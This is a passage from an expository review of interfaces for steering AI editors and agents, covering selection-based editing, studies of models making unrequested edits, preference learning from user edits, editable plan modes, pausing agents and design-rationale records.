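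Six of the eight heavy users Amin and colleagues questioned were frustrated that they had to either accept an output as it was or regenerate all of it. One asked for a correction to the third paragraph of an essay and got a completely different essay. Another wrote very long prompts listing the paragraphs that had to stay exactly the same. Seven of the eight edited outputs by hand instead of asking for revisions, and one of them copied single paragraphs into new chats, revised them there and put the document back together. One user was reluctant to ask for changes, even when dissatisfied, for fear of ruining what already worked.

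### How DirectGPT works

DirectGPT is a prototype by Masson and colleagues for editing text, code and simple drawings with a language model. It shows the current version of the work in a fixed place instead of adding each new version to the end of a chat.

Suppose the organiser opens her invitation in it and selects the phrase "a large and distinguished audience". The prompt box shows that her prompt will apply only to that phrase. She types "more modest", and the phrase pulses while the model works. The new wording replaces it, with the change highlighted. She only had to type what Masson and colleagues call the verb, because her selection supplied the noun.

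Because the two are separate, DirectGPT can reuse the verb. It adds a "more modest" button to a toolbar, which she can click before selecting another boastful phrase. If she dislikes the result, she can press undo, which reverses the whole command. If she had applied the prompt to five phrases at once, one undo would restore all five.

Users can also drag an object into the prompt to show what they mean. In one example, the user types "draw a black line from here to there", then drops a flower petal onto "here" and a point on the canvas onto "there". This makes the request clearer, but the model could still change other parts of the drawing.

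### The DirectGPT study

Masson and colleagues compared DirectGPT with a replica of ChatGPT in a within-subjects study, using GPT-3.5 Turbo for both. The 12 participants were aged 20 to 34 and had all used ChatGPT and written code before. Each did 12 tasks with each interface, with a limit of three minutes per task. Tasks included replacing words in passages from novels with synonyms and adding a stem and leaves to a drawing of a flower.

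| Measure | DirectGPT | ChatGPT replica |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 56 s | 1 min 57 s |
| Tasks stopped by the time limit | 8% | 35% |
| Prompts per task | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Words per prompt | 5.8 | 20.0 |
| Participants' rating of how close they came to the target, out of 5 | 4.84 | 3.89 |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 92 | 53 |

The advantage was smaller for code. Participants still worked faster with DirectGPT, but they came about equally close to the target with both interfaces. Some explained that code is easy to refer to in words because it has parts like "the first inner loop", while prose has no such labels. With the chat interface, participants also struggled to check that nothing else in a text had changed, which one called "basically impossible".

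The tasks suited DirectGPT because three-quarters of them involved local changes. For the rest, such as putting a whole passage into the future tense, participants typed ordinary prompts without selecting anything. GPT-3.5 Turbo also made mistakes that a current model might avoid, such as removing a smiley face's eyes when someone asked it to remove the nose. The researchers gave participants a target for every task, so the study shows that selection helps people who already know what they want to change. Masson and colleagues accept that it may help less with exploratory work. The organiser could have fixed her second paragraph with DirectGPT, but it would not have helped her discover that she wanted a workshop.

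Later tools develop the idea for writers. Textoshop borrows from drawing software, letting writers drag a passage to shorten or expand it and choose a tone as an illustrator chooses a colour. InkSync shows a model's suggestions in the document as edits writers can accept, and warns them when an edit introduces new information. Visual Studio Code similarly lets programmers keep or undo pending code edits one at a time.

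### Keeping the rest of the document unchanged

An interface can ask the model to change only the selection, or it can make other changes impossible. DirectGPT does the latter for selected text. Let A be the text before the selection, s the selection and B the text after it. The model receives s, along with A and B for context, and returns only a replacement, s′. The software then builds the new document:

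A + s + B → A + s′ + B

A and B stay unchanged because the model never writes them. Even if it produces a terrible s′ that isn't what the user asked for, only the selected text changes.

Users can't see whether this guarantee holds. One of Amin and colleagues' interviewees asked how anyone would know that such a tool wasn't silently changing the text around the selection. The interface can mark every difference between the old and new versions, and ordinary software rather than the model should make the comparison.

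Some requests can't be limited to a small part of the text. If the organiser asks for a friendlier invitation, the model may need to change every sentence. Masson and colleagues suggest marking edits for the user to accept or reject, as word processors do with tracked changes. She could then keep the new greeting and reject a new date that she never asked for. But some changes depend on each other. If the model moved the workshop to a different room on a different day and she accepted only the new room, she would invite people to a room she hadn't booked for that day. Grouping linked changes would help, as would putting any change to a date, price or name at the top, since people sometimes approve things without reading them.

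Hand edits need protection too. If the organiser rewrites a paragraph herself and the agent later regenerates the invitation from an older copy in its context, her paragraph could disappear. The software should give the model the current version before each edit and let her lock passages she considers finished.

### How often models make unrequested changes

In 2026, several groups measured how well models preserve a file while editing it. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, asked 19 models to make a change to a document and then reverse it. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would recover the original ledger. After ten round trips, or 20 edits, the three best models had lost an average of 25 percent of the content, and all 19 models had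 lost an average of about 50 percent.

About 80 percent of the total loss came from round trips in which the score fell by at least ten points, and even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had at least one such drop in 38 percent of runs. A user who checked the first few edits and found them perfect could therefore be wrong to trust the rest. Giving models basic tools for reading, writing and running code didn't help. GPT-5.4 preserved 71.5 percent of the content without tools and 68.3 percent with them.

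These figures don't isolate unrequested changes. The score falls both when a model carries out the request badly, such as by dropping an entry while splitting the ledger, and when it does something nobody asked for, such as altering an unrelated amount. Microsoft Research's later clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the losses with verification and specialised tools, and that average losses in Python code were below 1 percent.

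Researchers can measure unnecessary edits more precisely in code, because they can plant a bug and know exactly how small the repair should be. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted bugs in 400 short Python functions. One function needed only a one-line correction, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, and its version passed the same tests. On average, models' successful repairs exceeded the necessary change by 0.195, or nearly a fifth of the function's length. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced this to 0.131 and slightly increased the share of successful repairs. The instruction is worth including, but it protects the code much less than limiting what the model can write.

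Office files can also change in places the user doesn't see. Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, distinguish over-editing, which changes things the user didn't authorise, from under-editing, which leaves out necessary updates. On their 50 easiest tasks, OpenAI's Codex made every requested change but failed eight of the stricter checks, each time because a hidden worksheet had become visible. This would matter a great deal to the organiser if she kept speakers' fees on a hidden sheet and then sent the budget to a sponsor, even though the workbook might still be usable. Wu and Wu did not test the three products in their study under matched conditions, so they present the results as diagnostic and not as a fair comparison.

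A comparison of visible text would miss that change. *ACE* (2026), an AI editor for slide presentations, uses a more thorough method. It gives every slide and object a permanent identifier, so software can list what the agent added, removed or modified since the original. ACE sends this list to another model that judges the edit, but an interface could also show it to the user.

At least one agent can now edit Word documents about as reliably as people do. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on 546 single edits and 96 combinations of edits, checking both the requested change and selected properties that should have stayed the same. Claude Code with Opus 5 passed 87.5 percent of the single edits, while three people averaged 85.2 percent. It passed 84.4 percent of the combinations, and the people passed 69.4 percent. The other seven agents passed between 47 and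 68 percent of the single edits. These figures can't show how often each agent over-edited, because a failure could mean either a missed request or an unwanted change, and the checks didn't cover the whole document. *WordInferBench* (2026) gives a separate score for preserving what shouldn't change, which would be more useful to someone deciding how closely to check an agent's work.

### When one change should lead to others

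Limiting the model to a selection prevents over-editing but makes under-editing more likely. If the organiser changes 200 to 20 in the plan and nothing else can change, the phrase "a packed auditorium" may remain. This is another hidden dependency that searching for "200" wouldn't find.

Kruthof (2026) tested in *EditPropBench* whether models update phrases that depend indirectly on an edited fact. He changed one fact in each of a set of artificial research papers, such as reducing the size of a dataset from 215 documents to 80. If the paper also called the dataset "neither tiny nor sprawling" or mentioned "a few hundred items", those descriptions would need to change too. Models were nearly perfect at updating sentences that repeated the number, but the five systems tested updated only 15 to 70 percent of the indirect descriptions. Planning before editing didn't necessarily help, since Claude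 Opus scored 56 percent with a plan and 70 percent without one.

The organiser therefore needs the model to check text outside her selection but not rewrite it without her approval. When she changes 200 to 20, the software could make that edit immediately, then list other passages that seem to depend on it and propose a change to each. She could accept the new catering order and reject a change to the history of last year's event, where 200 was the correct figure. The list would probably miss some passages, so she should still read the plan before sending it.

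### Learning preferences from edits

A system can also use someone's edits to predict what she will want next time. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this called CIPHER. Suppose the agent drafts an email to a speaker and the organiser edits it. If she changes more than a set amount, CIPHER prompts a language model to infer a preference that would explain her edits. It stores that preference, such as "informal and short", with a numerical representation of the situation. When she next needs an email, CIPHER finds the most similar past situations, combines their preferences and adds the result to the agent's prompt.

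Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summaries and emails, with GPT-4 as both the writing assistant and the user who edited its drafts. The simulated user had different preferences for different material, such as bullet points for Wikipedia articles and playful storytelling for news. Over 200 rounds, the best versions of CIPHER reduced editing by 31 percent for summaries and 73 percent for emails. Two simpler methods learned one general preference and applied it everywhere. They reduced editing for emails but increased it by 20 and 35 percent for summaries compared with no learning, which shows that a preference learned in one situation can do harm in another.

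CIPHER's own guesses were often wrong too. For summaries, the preference it inferred was closer to the right one than to any other 48 to 57 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

Gao and colleagues also assumed that a lasting preference lay behind every edit. The simulated user in their test never made a one-off correction or changed its mind, but the organiser might do both. If she changes "Dear Professor" to "Dear Ada" because Ada is an old friend, the system might start greeting strangers by their first names. If she cuts the attendance from 200 to 20 for one event, it might infer that she likes small events and plan next year's public lecture for 20 people.

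Once CIPHER has learned a mistaken preference, a lack of edits can reinforce it. When the user makes few or no changes to a draft, the method treats the preference behind that draft as correct and stores it again with the new situation. The user may leave a draft alone because they agree with it, but they may also be in a hurry or not notice what the preference changed.

Gao and colleagues point out that users can read and correct preferences written in ordinary words, but they didn't test whether people would. For the organiser, a useful list would show each inferred preference beside the edit that led to it and let her choose whether it applies to this event, emails to friends, or everything. The narrowest setting should be the default, since she can easily widen it later but may never notice if it is too broad. She should also be able to delete an entry. With a method like CIPHER, the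 software would then also have to remove the copies it stored after later drafts, or the deleted preference could return.

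## Editing an agent's plan before and during the work

With direct editing, the organiser changes something the agent has already made. If the agent shows her a plan first, she can change the work before it happens. For example, if she asks it to prepare her workshop for twenty people, it might propose to draft a timetable that gives each participant 15 minutes to introduce their work, book a room with rows of seats, order lunch and write to everyone. She can swap the rows of seats for tables by changing a few words in the plan. If she notices the seating only after the agent has booked the room, she may have to find another one.

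But she has to imagine the result from a description. Fifteen minutes each sounds harmless, and she might not notice that twenty introductions take five hours until she sees the timetable. She might then realise that she wants people to skip them and start on the problem. A plan helps her change direction only if she sees something revealing while she can still change the remaining steps.

### What each stage lets the user change

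In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) describe a plan mode they built for an AI agent in Microsoft Excel. The agent first reads the workbook and asks clarifying questions. In their example, a user called Khushi wants a household budget, and the agent asks which period it should cover and where her income comes from. She answers in the chat but skips a question about charts. The agent has instructions not to repeat questions, so it makes an assumption if it needs one and states it in the plan.

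The plan has at most seven steps of one sentence each, without technical details. It stays in its own pane, where Khushi can add, delete, reorder or reword steps. She removes a category for debt payments, then asks in the chat for a chart of her spending. The agent can read her workbook but can't change it until she presses a button to execute the plan. She runs the first four steps, looks at the unfinished budget and then runs the rest. Kumar and colleagues used two agents to keep planning and execution separate. In early experiments, a single agent sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet when it was supposed to be planning.

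Some agents also revise the plan after work has begun. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name in which a team of agents browses the web, writes code and handles files. A lead agent keeps checking whether the current step is complete and whether the plan needs to change. If the plan needs to change, it proposes a new one and asks the user to approve it. The user can also interrupt at any time.

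| Stage | What the organiser can change cheaply | What she may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | A fact or preference the agent asks about, such as the number of days | Anything the agent doesn't ask about |
| Proposed steps and edits | A wrong assumption, a missing step or the order of the work | What the finished result will look like |
| Approval | Whether the work starts at all | A mistake in a plan that sounds sensible |
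| Partial execution | Every step that has not run yet | Problems that appear only in later steps |
| Replanning | The rest of the plan, after seeing some results | Earlier work that no longer fits |

Reading the proposed steps can reveal a disagreement that questions about the goal would not. Mozannar and colleagues describe someone who asks an agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's website officially sells the right one. The request was clear, so the agent had no reason to ask for clarification, and the user could correct the method only because the plan mentioned it.

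Agents commonly ask users questions and seek their approval, but few let users run only part of a plan. In June 2026, Kumar and colleagues surveyed four coding agents (Claude Code, Visual Studio Code's agent, Cursor and Cline) and Shortcut AI, a spreadsheet agent. All five asked clarifying questions and could not change the user's work while planning. None let users edit the steps directly in the interface or run only some of them, though these products change often.

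### Microsoft's plan mode study

Kumar and colleagues tested their plan mode with 24 people who used spreadsheets regularly. Each person did one task in plan mode and a similar one in "act mode", where the same agent started work immediately. Some people made a personal budget and a personal schedule. Others searched one dataset for their next holiday and another for a film to watch. Participants had about 15 minutes for each task, and the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

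| Average per task | Plan mode | Act mode |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10.4 min | 8.8 min |
| Conversation turns | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Turns spent refining the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| New requirements | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Further details about earlier requirements | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Changes to earlier requirements | 0.6 | 0.4 |

People answered 88 of the 99 questions the agent asked. With plan mode, they gave 44 percent of their requirements in reply to questions and 14 percent after the agent had edited the spreadsheet. In act mode, more than 41 percent came after an edit. The number of new requirements hardly differed between the modes, so plan mode mainly led people to state the same requirements earlier and in more detail. With plan mode, the model also generated about a third less text, probably because the agent had less to redo.

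People used the plan itself much less. Ten of the 24 changed the first plan, through the chat or in the interface. Only two edited steps in the plan pane, and six ran part of the plan before the rest. Yet 14 people spoke positively about being able to edit or rearrange the steps. Kumar and colleagues suggest that such features can be valuable even when nobody uses them, because they give people a sense of control.

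The two modes produced similar spreadsheets. Budgets made in act mode had more tables (a median of 10.5, compared with 4.5 in plan mode) but only slightly more kinds of content. On almost every question about creativity and collaboration, more people preferred plan mode, though they found it required more attention to the tool. When they rated each spreadsheet separately, 22 were very satisfied with the one from plan mode and 23 with the one from act mode.

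People who created spreadsheets strongly preferred plan mode, while those who analysed data preferred it less strongly. Nine people who began both tasks with many requirements enjoyed act mode more. People who refined their spreadsheets in both modes were more neutral than the rest. Seven participants said act mode made refinement easier or quicker, and one of them said, "You can just change your mind on the fly."

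That remark is a reason to be cautious about the organiser's case. In both modes, people changed an earlier requirement less than once per task on average, so the study provides little evidence of how plan mode works when a goal changes. A household budget is also familiar enough that people can answer most questions about it from memory.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the preference. The plan mode tutorial demonstrated the mode's controls, but the act mode tutorial did not, which may have influenced participants' opinions. Almost none of the participants had used a spreadsheet agent before. Kumar and colleagues work for Microsoft, which has since released a plan mode in Excel Copilot based on their findings. They acknowledge the tutorial problem and the possible bias from their employer.

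Plan mode took 1.6 minutes longer per task, even though people spent fewer turns on refinement. If a plan sometimes prevents an hour of rework, plan mode saves time overall when that happens in more than about 2.7 percent of tasks (1.6 ÷ 60). Planning may never save enough time to make up for the extra 1.6 minutes on a budget that the agent can correct in seconds, but it easily could on a room booking with a deposit.

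### Plausible plans and tired reviewers

The 14 people who accepted the agent's first plan may have been right to, but approval offers little protection if people can't tell a good plan from a bad one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) found that plausible but flawed plans easily misled users, according to *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026). It also found that involving users during execution can significantly improve an agent's performance but takes a lot of mental effort, according to *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026).

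A plan can be hard to check because its mistakes are often omissions. If the organiser's plan has no step for asking participants what they can eat, nothing on the screen looks wrong. To notice the missing step, she would have to compare the plan with her own idea of how to organise a workshop, and she may not have one yet.

People also check less carefully as they get tired. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, a different research group (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 people at its own lab to repair faulty plans. Each plan set out how a team of agents would answer a question, such as how far apart two sports stars were born. Participants saw the plan as a flowchart, with a box for each step and arrows showing which steps used the results of others. They answered eight questions in sessions of 70 to 171 minutes.

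Ten of the 13 participants preferred to inspect and correct a plan before running it. The other three ran it early and used the failures to find what to fix. As the sessions went on, participants came to trust the AI's help with editing the plan more, and they went from examining intermediate results carefully to accepting plausible answers without checking. They used language models every day and had rated their habit of verifying AI answers at 5.3 out of 7.

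A user may notice a problem and still not correct it. In a study by Mozannar and colleagues, one participant realised that the agent was looking up aquarium prices somewhere other than the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Asking people to approve more plans won't necessarily make them more careful.

### Changing one step of a plan

If the organiser finds a problem in the plan, she can correct it in several ways. He et al. built a planning tool, AMBIPOM, to compare them. Users can comment on the whole plan and have the model rewrite it, or select some steps and have it rewrite only those. They can also edit the plan's boxes and arrows themselves, or ask the model to merge several steps or split one.

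Participants used the full tool in one session and, in the other, a simpler version that offered only comments on the whole plan and basic editing by hand. He et al. expected the extra options to produce better plans, but people made slightly better ones with the simpler version. Commenting on selected steps did reduce back-and-forth, and merging and splitting took less mental effort than making the same changes by hand. Participants mixed these methods, often asking for a broad rewrite and then correcting details by hand. They saw a rewrite of the whole plan as easy but risky, like rolling dice.

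In 169 of their 178 written comments, participants told the model what change to make, and in the other nine they described a problem and left the remedy to the model. The tasks encouraged such specific instructions because every question had a right answer and people could work out what the plan needed. But the organiser may only be able to say that the timetable feels too much like a conference. An interface for her should accept that as a starting point and offer several ways to change the plan.

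He and colleagues also tested how well a model could repair plans by following written instructions. They damaged 200 sound plans in various ways to make 1,150 test cases, and gave the model instructions for repairing each one. For a set of mathematics problems, they ran the repaired plans and checked the final answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the five kinds of repair they tested, and the average for all five.

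| Repair | Model rewrites whole plan | Model sees and rewrites selected steps | Model sees whole plan but rewrites selected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a step | 86.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| Add a missing step | 86.0% | 12.8% | 37.8% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76.0% | 2.0% | 40.0% |
| Average | 84.0% | 54.5% | 65.7% |

Limiting the rewrite to selected steps kept the rest of the plan unchanged, while rewriting the whole plan sometimes altered steps that should have stayed the same. The limit did no harm when only the wording needed to change, but it often failed when the repair changed how steps fitted together. For example, if the organiser asks for a new step to collect dietary requirements, that step is useful only if the lunch order uses the answers. A model that sees only part of the plan can easily add the new step without updating the lunch order.

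The gap may not be entirely due to how much the model could see or change. Instructions for the whole plan named each step by its identifier, while those for selected steps referred to the selection more vaguely. The percentages for selected steps also exclude repairs that the software could not fit back into the plan. Still, showing the model the whole plan raised the average from 54.5 to 65.7 percent. As with edits to a document, the model should read the whole plan but ask the organiser before changing anything outside her selection.

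### Planning again after seeing results

In Cocoa, which Feng and colleagues built for scientific researchers, planning continues while the work is under way. A researcher highlights a question in a project document, and the agent offers several plans for answering it. After choosing one, she can edit the steps as she would any bulleted list and assign each to herself or the agent. She can run the steps one at a time or let the agent continue until it reaches a step assigned to her.

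Someone using Cocoa can also edit the result of a step. If the agent finds twelve papers, she can delete two and add one it missed, and the next step will use her list. If she edits a step so much that later steps no longer make sense, Cocoa replaces them with new suggestions. An organiser could also delete the introductions from a draft timetable this way before the agent used it to choose a room.

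In a study in late 2024, 16 researchers worked on open questions from their own projects, once with Cocoa and once with an ordinary chat interface. Both used the same GPT-4o agent. Of the 86 completed steps in their Cocoa plans, participants edited 28, or 32.6 percent (a table in the paper misprints this as 36.5). They also added 12 steps and deleted four.

Participants found Cocoa easier to steer than the chat interface, with median ratings of 4 and 3 out of 5 (p = .005). The two interfaces did not differ significantly in ease of use or in how useful participants found the results. With the chat interface, participants spent 54.1 percent of the session inspecting results and 3.1 percent asking for changes to them. With Cocoa, they spent 33.6 percent inspecting results and 15.2 percent changing them or completing steps themselves.

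Some users found new directions this way. One wanted papers about practical applications, but the agent suggested search terms she didn't expect. She kept some because they broadened her idea of what a solution could be, and removed others before continuing. She could hardly have asked for those terms beforehand, and she might not have thought of them even if the agent had asked her a question.

Seven of the 16 then used Cocoa for a week on their own research. In the lab, most had given every step to the agent, partly because they were curious and short of time. During the week, they kept more steps for themselves, such as close reading, developing arguments and running experiments. One often kept the last step because it involved the project's main innovation, and he didn't trust the agent with that. All seven had volunteered after the first study and worked in or near computer science,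 so other people might divide the work differently.

Feng and colleagues found that the best length for a plan depends on the task. Participants liked a full plan for a literature review, which follows a fairly predictable course. For brainstorming, some wanted to plan one step at a time, because they didn't know what to do next until they saw the result of the previous one. Some participants also wanted to keep steps that Cocoa had replaced, since the old results could still be useful. One participant wanted a similar way to stop and redirect a model's reasoning.

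Magentic-UI gives people more freedom to interrupt, but they found it harder to get the system to follow their changes. Mozannar and colleagues asked 12 people to supervise three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing aquarium tickets. At least seven edited a plan before it ran, usually to add a personal preference. Ten tried to change something during the work, with mixed success. One complained that the system seemed to have a "set idea" and did not adapt when she added an option.

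Four participants wanted to go back to a completed step, change it and continue from there. Three found it excessive to have to approve the new plan after requesting a change. The system could treat the request as approval and ask for confirmation only if the new plan includes something the user did not request.

Mozannar and colleagues also tested whether occasional help makes an agent more accurate, with language models simulating the users. On 162 questions from a benchmark called GAIA, the agents succeeded 30.3 percent of the time alone and 51.9 percent with a simulated user who had a person's solution plan for each question. The agents asked this user for help during the work in only 10 percent of tasks. But the simulated user also gave feedback on the plans and supplied the final answer in 18 percent of tasks, so the improvement did not come from those requests alone. The test shows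 how much a user's knowledge can help, but it is less encouraging for users who are still working out what they want.

### Pausing at consequential steps

Sabouri and colleagues involve the user more with Pista, an Excel agent that pauses during its work. They first gave eight people an early version that paused after each step and let them correct it. All eight found these local corrections useful, but five hesitated to make them because they couldn't predict what would happen to later steps. The early version also had no way to compare alternatives, and one participant complained that he couldn't reverse a step. Many tiny steps interrupted people too often, while large ones were hard to check.

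Pista pauses when the agent changes data or a formula, or makes a decision that affects later steps. It groups minor operations with the change they serve. At each pause, it explains what the agent did and shows the formula and the cells it uses. The user can ask a question, request a correction or continue. Before any work starts, Pista lists decisions the user may want to make, such as how to treat missing values, and the user can edit this list.

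If a correction affects later steps, Pista creates a branch. Suppose the agent has calculated the cost of lunch for 20 people over two days and used the total to set a participation fee. The organiser then changes the calculation to one day. Pista keeps the original sequence and redoes the later steps, including the fee, on a new branch. She can switch between the two. Branching lets her see what an edit changes without losing the first version, but it doesn't show her the effects in advance.

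Sixteen people then compared Pista with a version that had none of these features and only did the work and summarised it. They were aged 21 to 31. Twelve were graduate students and four worked in financial analytics. Each person did one spreadsheet task with each version. The tasks involved formulas, summaries and data cleaning, and each had five requirements that Sabouri and colleagues could check.

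| Measure | Pista | Version without its features |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Problems noticed per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

People also wrote fewer prompts with Pista. The paper gives two averages, 3.18 and 2.19 per session, both below the 4.00 for the other version. Fifteen of the 16 participants used branching, typically three times. Ten used the explanations, nine the list of decisions and six the display of formulas. Participants rated Pista as more helpful and easier to guide, and 12 said it made them feel more ownership of the result.

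The gain in understanding is the most convincing result, because it does not rely only on people's opinions. After each task, the researchers asked participants to explain what the agent had done and why, then counted the procedures, reasons, formulas and errors in each explanation. Participants mentioned significantly more of these after using Pista (p = .015). One said that Pista showed her a discrepancy that would otherwise have made the result zero.

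But better understanding didn't lead to noticeably better spreadsheets. People met about half the requirements with either version, and the small difference in problems noticed may be due to chance. Sabouri and colleagues argue that taking part in the work gives people well-founded trust in an agent. One participant said she trusted Pista more and so checked less thoroughly, which is worrying when nearly half the requirements remained unmet. The study didn't test whether people trusted correct steps more than incorrect ones, so it can't show that her trust was well founded.

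The study also doesn't report how long people took with each version, so we can't tell how much time the pauses added. People branched often, but they were working toward requirements that someone else had set, so they may have used branches more to repair mistakes or compare methods than to pursue a different goal.

### Approving, answering or taking part

These studies seem to differ on what gives people control over an agent's work. In the plan mode study, answering questions had the largest visible effect on what people told the agent. Sabouri and colleagues argue that people need to take part in decisions while the agent makes them, and that better ways of reviewing the result are not enough. Most plan modes rely on the user's approval before work begins.

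| Study | How people took part | Task | Main benefit | Effect on results | Cost in attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Answered questions and approved a plan | Personal budgets, schedules and choices | Less refinement; most preferred it | Similar spreadsheets | 1.6 more minutes per task |
| Feng and colleagues | Edited steps and intermediate results | Their own research questions | Easier to steer | Similar ratings of usefulness | More of the session spent changing results |
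| Sabouri and colleagues | Reviewed each consequential step | Spreadsheets with set requirements | Fuller explanations and shorter prompts | Similar success | A pause at each consequential step |
| He and colleagues | Repaired faulty plans | Questions with right answers | Less effort for some edits | Slightly better plans with basic options | Less checking as people tired |

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. People making a household budget already knew their income and spending, so an agent could get that information efficiently by asking. Pista's participants got their requirements from the researchers and needed to check whether the agent had met them. An agent can't learn that by asking the user beforehand, so showing people the work as it happened made more sense.

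The studies also measured different things. Kumar and colleagues counted what people asked for and compared the contents of the spreadsheets. Feng and colleagues relied on the researchers' own ratings of usefulness, while Sabouri and colleagues checked the results against fixed requirements. All three found that people felt more in control, but none found a clear improvement in the finished work. Feeling in control matters to users, but it is weak evidence that they changed the result.

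Answering an agent's questions lets the user influence only the subjects the agent raises. If it asks the organiser whether each introduction should last 10 or 15 minutes, she may choose 10 without considering whether she wants introductions at all. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the questions in their study steered people toward whatever the agent treated as important, and that this may be one reason the spreadsheets turned out alike. An agent could reduce the problem by asking at least one open question, such as what participants should achieve by the end of the workshop.

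Approval lets the user stop the work before it starts, but clicking "accept" gives the agent no information about what she wants beyond what is already in the plan. Approval also works only if she reads the plan and can spot what is wrong. It is most useful just before a step that she can't easily reverse, when even a small chance of stopping a mistake may be worth the interruption.

Taking part in each step gives a user the best chance of seeing something that changes her mind, but it also takes the most attention. Several of Magentic-UI's users wanted to leave it running in the background, and one said that watching it the whole time would defeat the purpose. If an agent pauses twenty times, the user may be pressing "continue" without reading by the time it reaches an important decision.

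Researchers would have to change the goal during an experiment to find out which method works best when goals change. Myers and colleagues did this with the imaginary, indecisive boss in their Photoshop study. A similar test could give people an agent that asks questions, shows a plan or pauses, then introduce a new requirement halfway through and measure how much of the final work met it and how long the change took. This still wouldn't show what happens when people discover a new goal themselves. For that, people would need to work on their own projects, as Cocoa's users did, and judge the results some time later.

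Until someone runs such a test, the organiser could combine the methods and focus her attention where it is most likely to matter. The agent can ask for her dates and spending limit, which she already knows, then draft a timetable and stop. When she sees five hours of introductions, she can remove them, and the agent can plan the room, lunch and invitations around what she now wants.

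## Rationales that people can inspect and revise

If the agent's plan has rows of seats, the organiser can swap them for tables. But the plan doesn't show why the agent chose rows, so when she drops the talks, she can't easily tell what else should change. If the agent had included a rationale, such as "rows of seats, because most of the day is talks", she would know that the seating depended on the talks and could look for other choices that did too.

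### Design rationale before AI

Designers tried to keep such records long before language models could write them. In 1970 Kunz and Rittel proposed IBIS (issue-based information systems). *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (Fischer, Lemke and colleagues, 1996) explains the method. An issue is a question that comes up during design, such as where to hold an event. Each possible answer is a position, and people write down arguments for and against it. They resolve the issue by deciding which positions to accept and which to reject.

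Raymond McCall, one of Fischer's co-authors, had pointed out in 1979 that IBIS had no way to show that the answer to one issue depended on the answer to another, and that it ignored questions nobody had debated. Both omissions matter for the organiser's headcount, because the venue depended on it and the agent simply assumed it was 200. McCall's method, PHI, treats every design question as an issue and links two issues whenever the answer to one influences the answer to the other.

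QOC (questions, options and criteria) is another notation for the same purpose. It sets each option against the criteria for judging it. In QOC, the agent's original choice of venue might look like this.

Question: which venue should the event use?

| Criterion | Lecture theatre | Hotel function room | Seminar room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats everyone (200 people; essential) | Yes | No | No |
| Has tables that people can move | No | Yes | Yes |
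| Costs under £1,000 a day | No | No | Yes |
| Is free on the chosen dates | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The seminar room meets three criteria and the lecture theatre only two, but the agent chose the theatre because it was the only room that met the essential criterion. The record has to show which criteria are essential, or the choice will look like a mistake.

Now the organiser changes 200 to 20. All three rooms now have enough seats, and the seminar room meets all four criteria. She doesn't have to search again, because the record still lists the rooms that the agent rejected. The University of Cape Town's *MSc-IT Study Material* describes how designers can use a design rationale this way, making a new decision in the light of the old one when the context changes.

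The old record may not include the option that is now best. The agent looked for these rooms while planning a conference, so it may never have considered a country house where twenty people could stay together. The costs may also be out of date. If she has already paid a deposit on the theatre, she should compare what she would still have to pay for each room.

### Who writes the record

In the 1970s, teams tried to use IBIS for the United Nations, the West German parliament and several other public bodies. Fischer and colleagues report that none of these attempts got past the pilot stage.

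PHI did better in one test. In 1984 an American physician worked full-time for 11 weeks with software for PHI and produced a record on health care policy equivalent to 500 single-spaced pages. He thought he couldn't have done it any other way. But the record itself was his goal. People designing something else had to write a record on top of their ordinary work, and many decided the effort outweighed the immediate benefit.

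McCall saw the same problem in 1985, when he asked two classes of about 20 students to record their reasons while designing a shopping centre. Once the students started drawing the buildings, it was practically impossible to get them to keep recording. He then had two other students document a five-person project in another teacher's class. These two students filled 175 pages, but their record also stopped soon after the drawing began, because the designers became unable or unwilling to talk to them. Fischer and colleagues concluded that software has to connect the arguments to the drawing itself.

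An AI agent could spare people most of the writing by recording why it picked the lecture theatre as it makes the booking, and attaching the reason to the booking. The organiser may need that reason an hour later, so she benefits much sooner than many of the earlier designers did.

But she still has to read the record, and 500 pages of reasons would be no use to her. She may also miss a benefit of writing it herself, since Fischer and colleagues argue that writing an idea down helps a designer move from having it to thinking critically about it. If the agent writes "200 guests, typical for the field", the organiser hasn't had to think about the number. The agent also can't record reasons she never expresses, such as a dislike of large events that she hasn't yet noticed. An interface could ask her to write one or two of the important reasons and leave the rest to the agent.

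### Hippo and editable reasoning

Before answering, reasoning models write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text similar to a rationale but often long and disorganised. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a prototype that lets people reorganise and edit this text before they see the answer.

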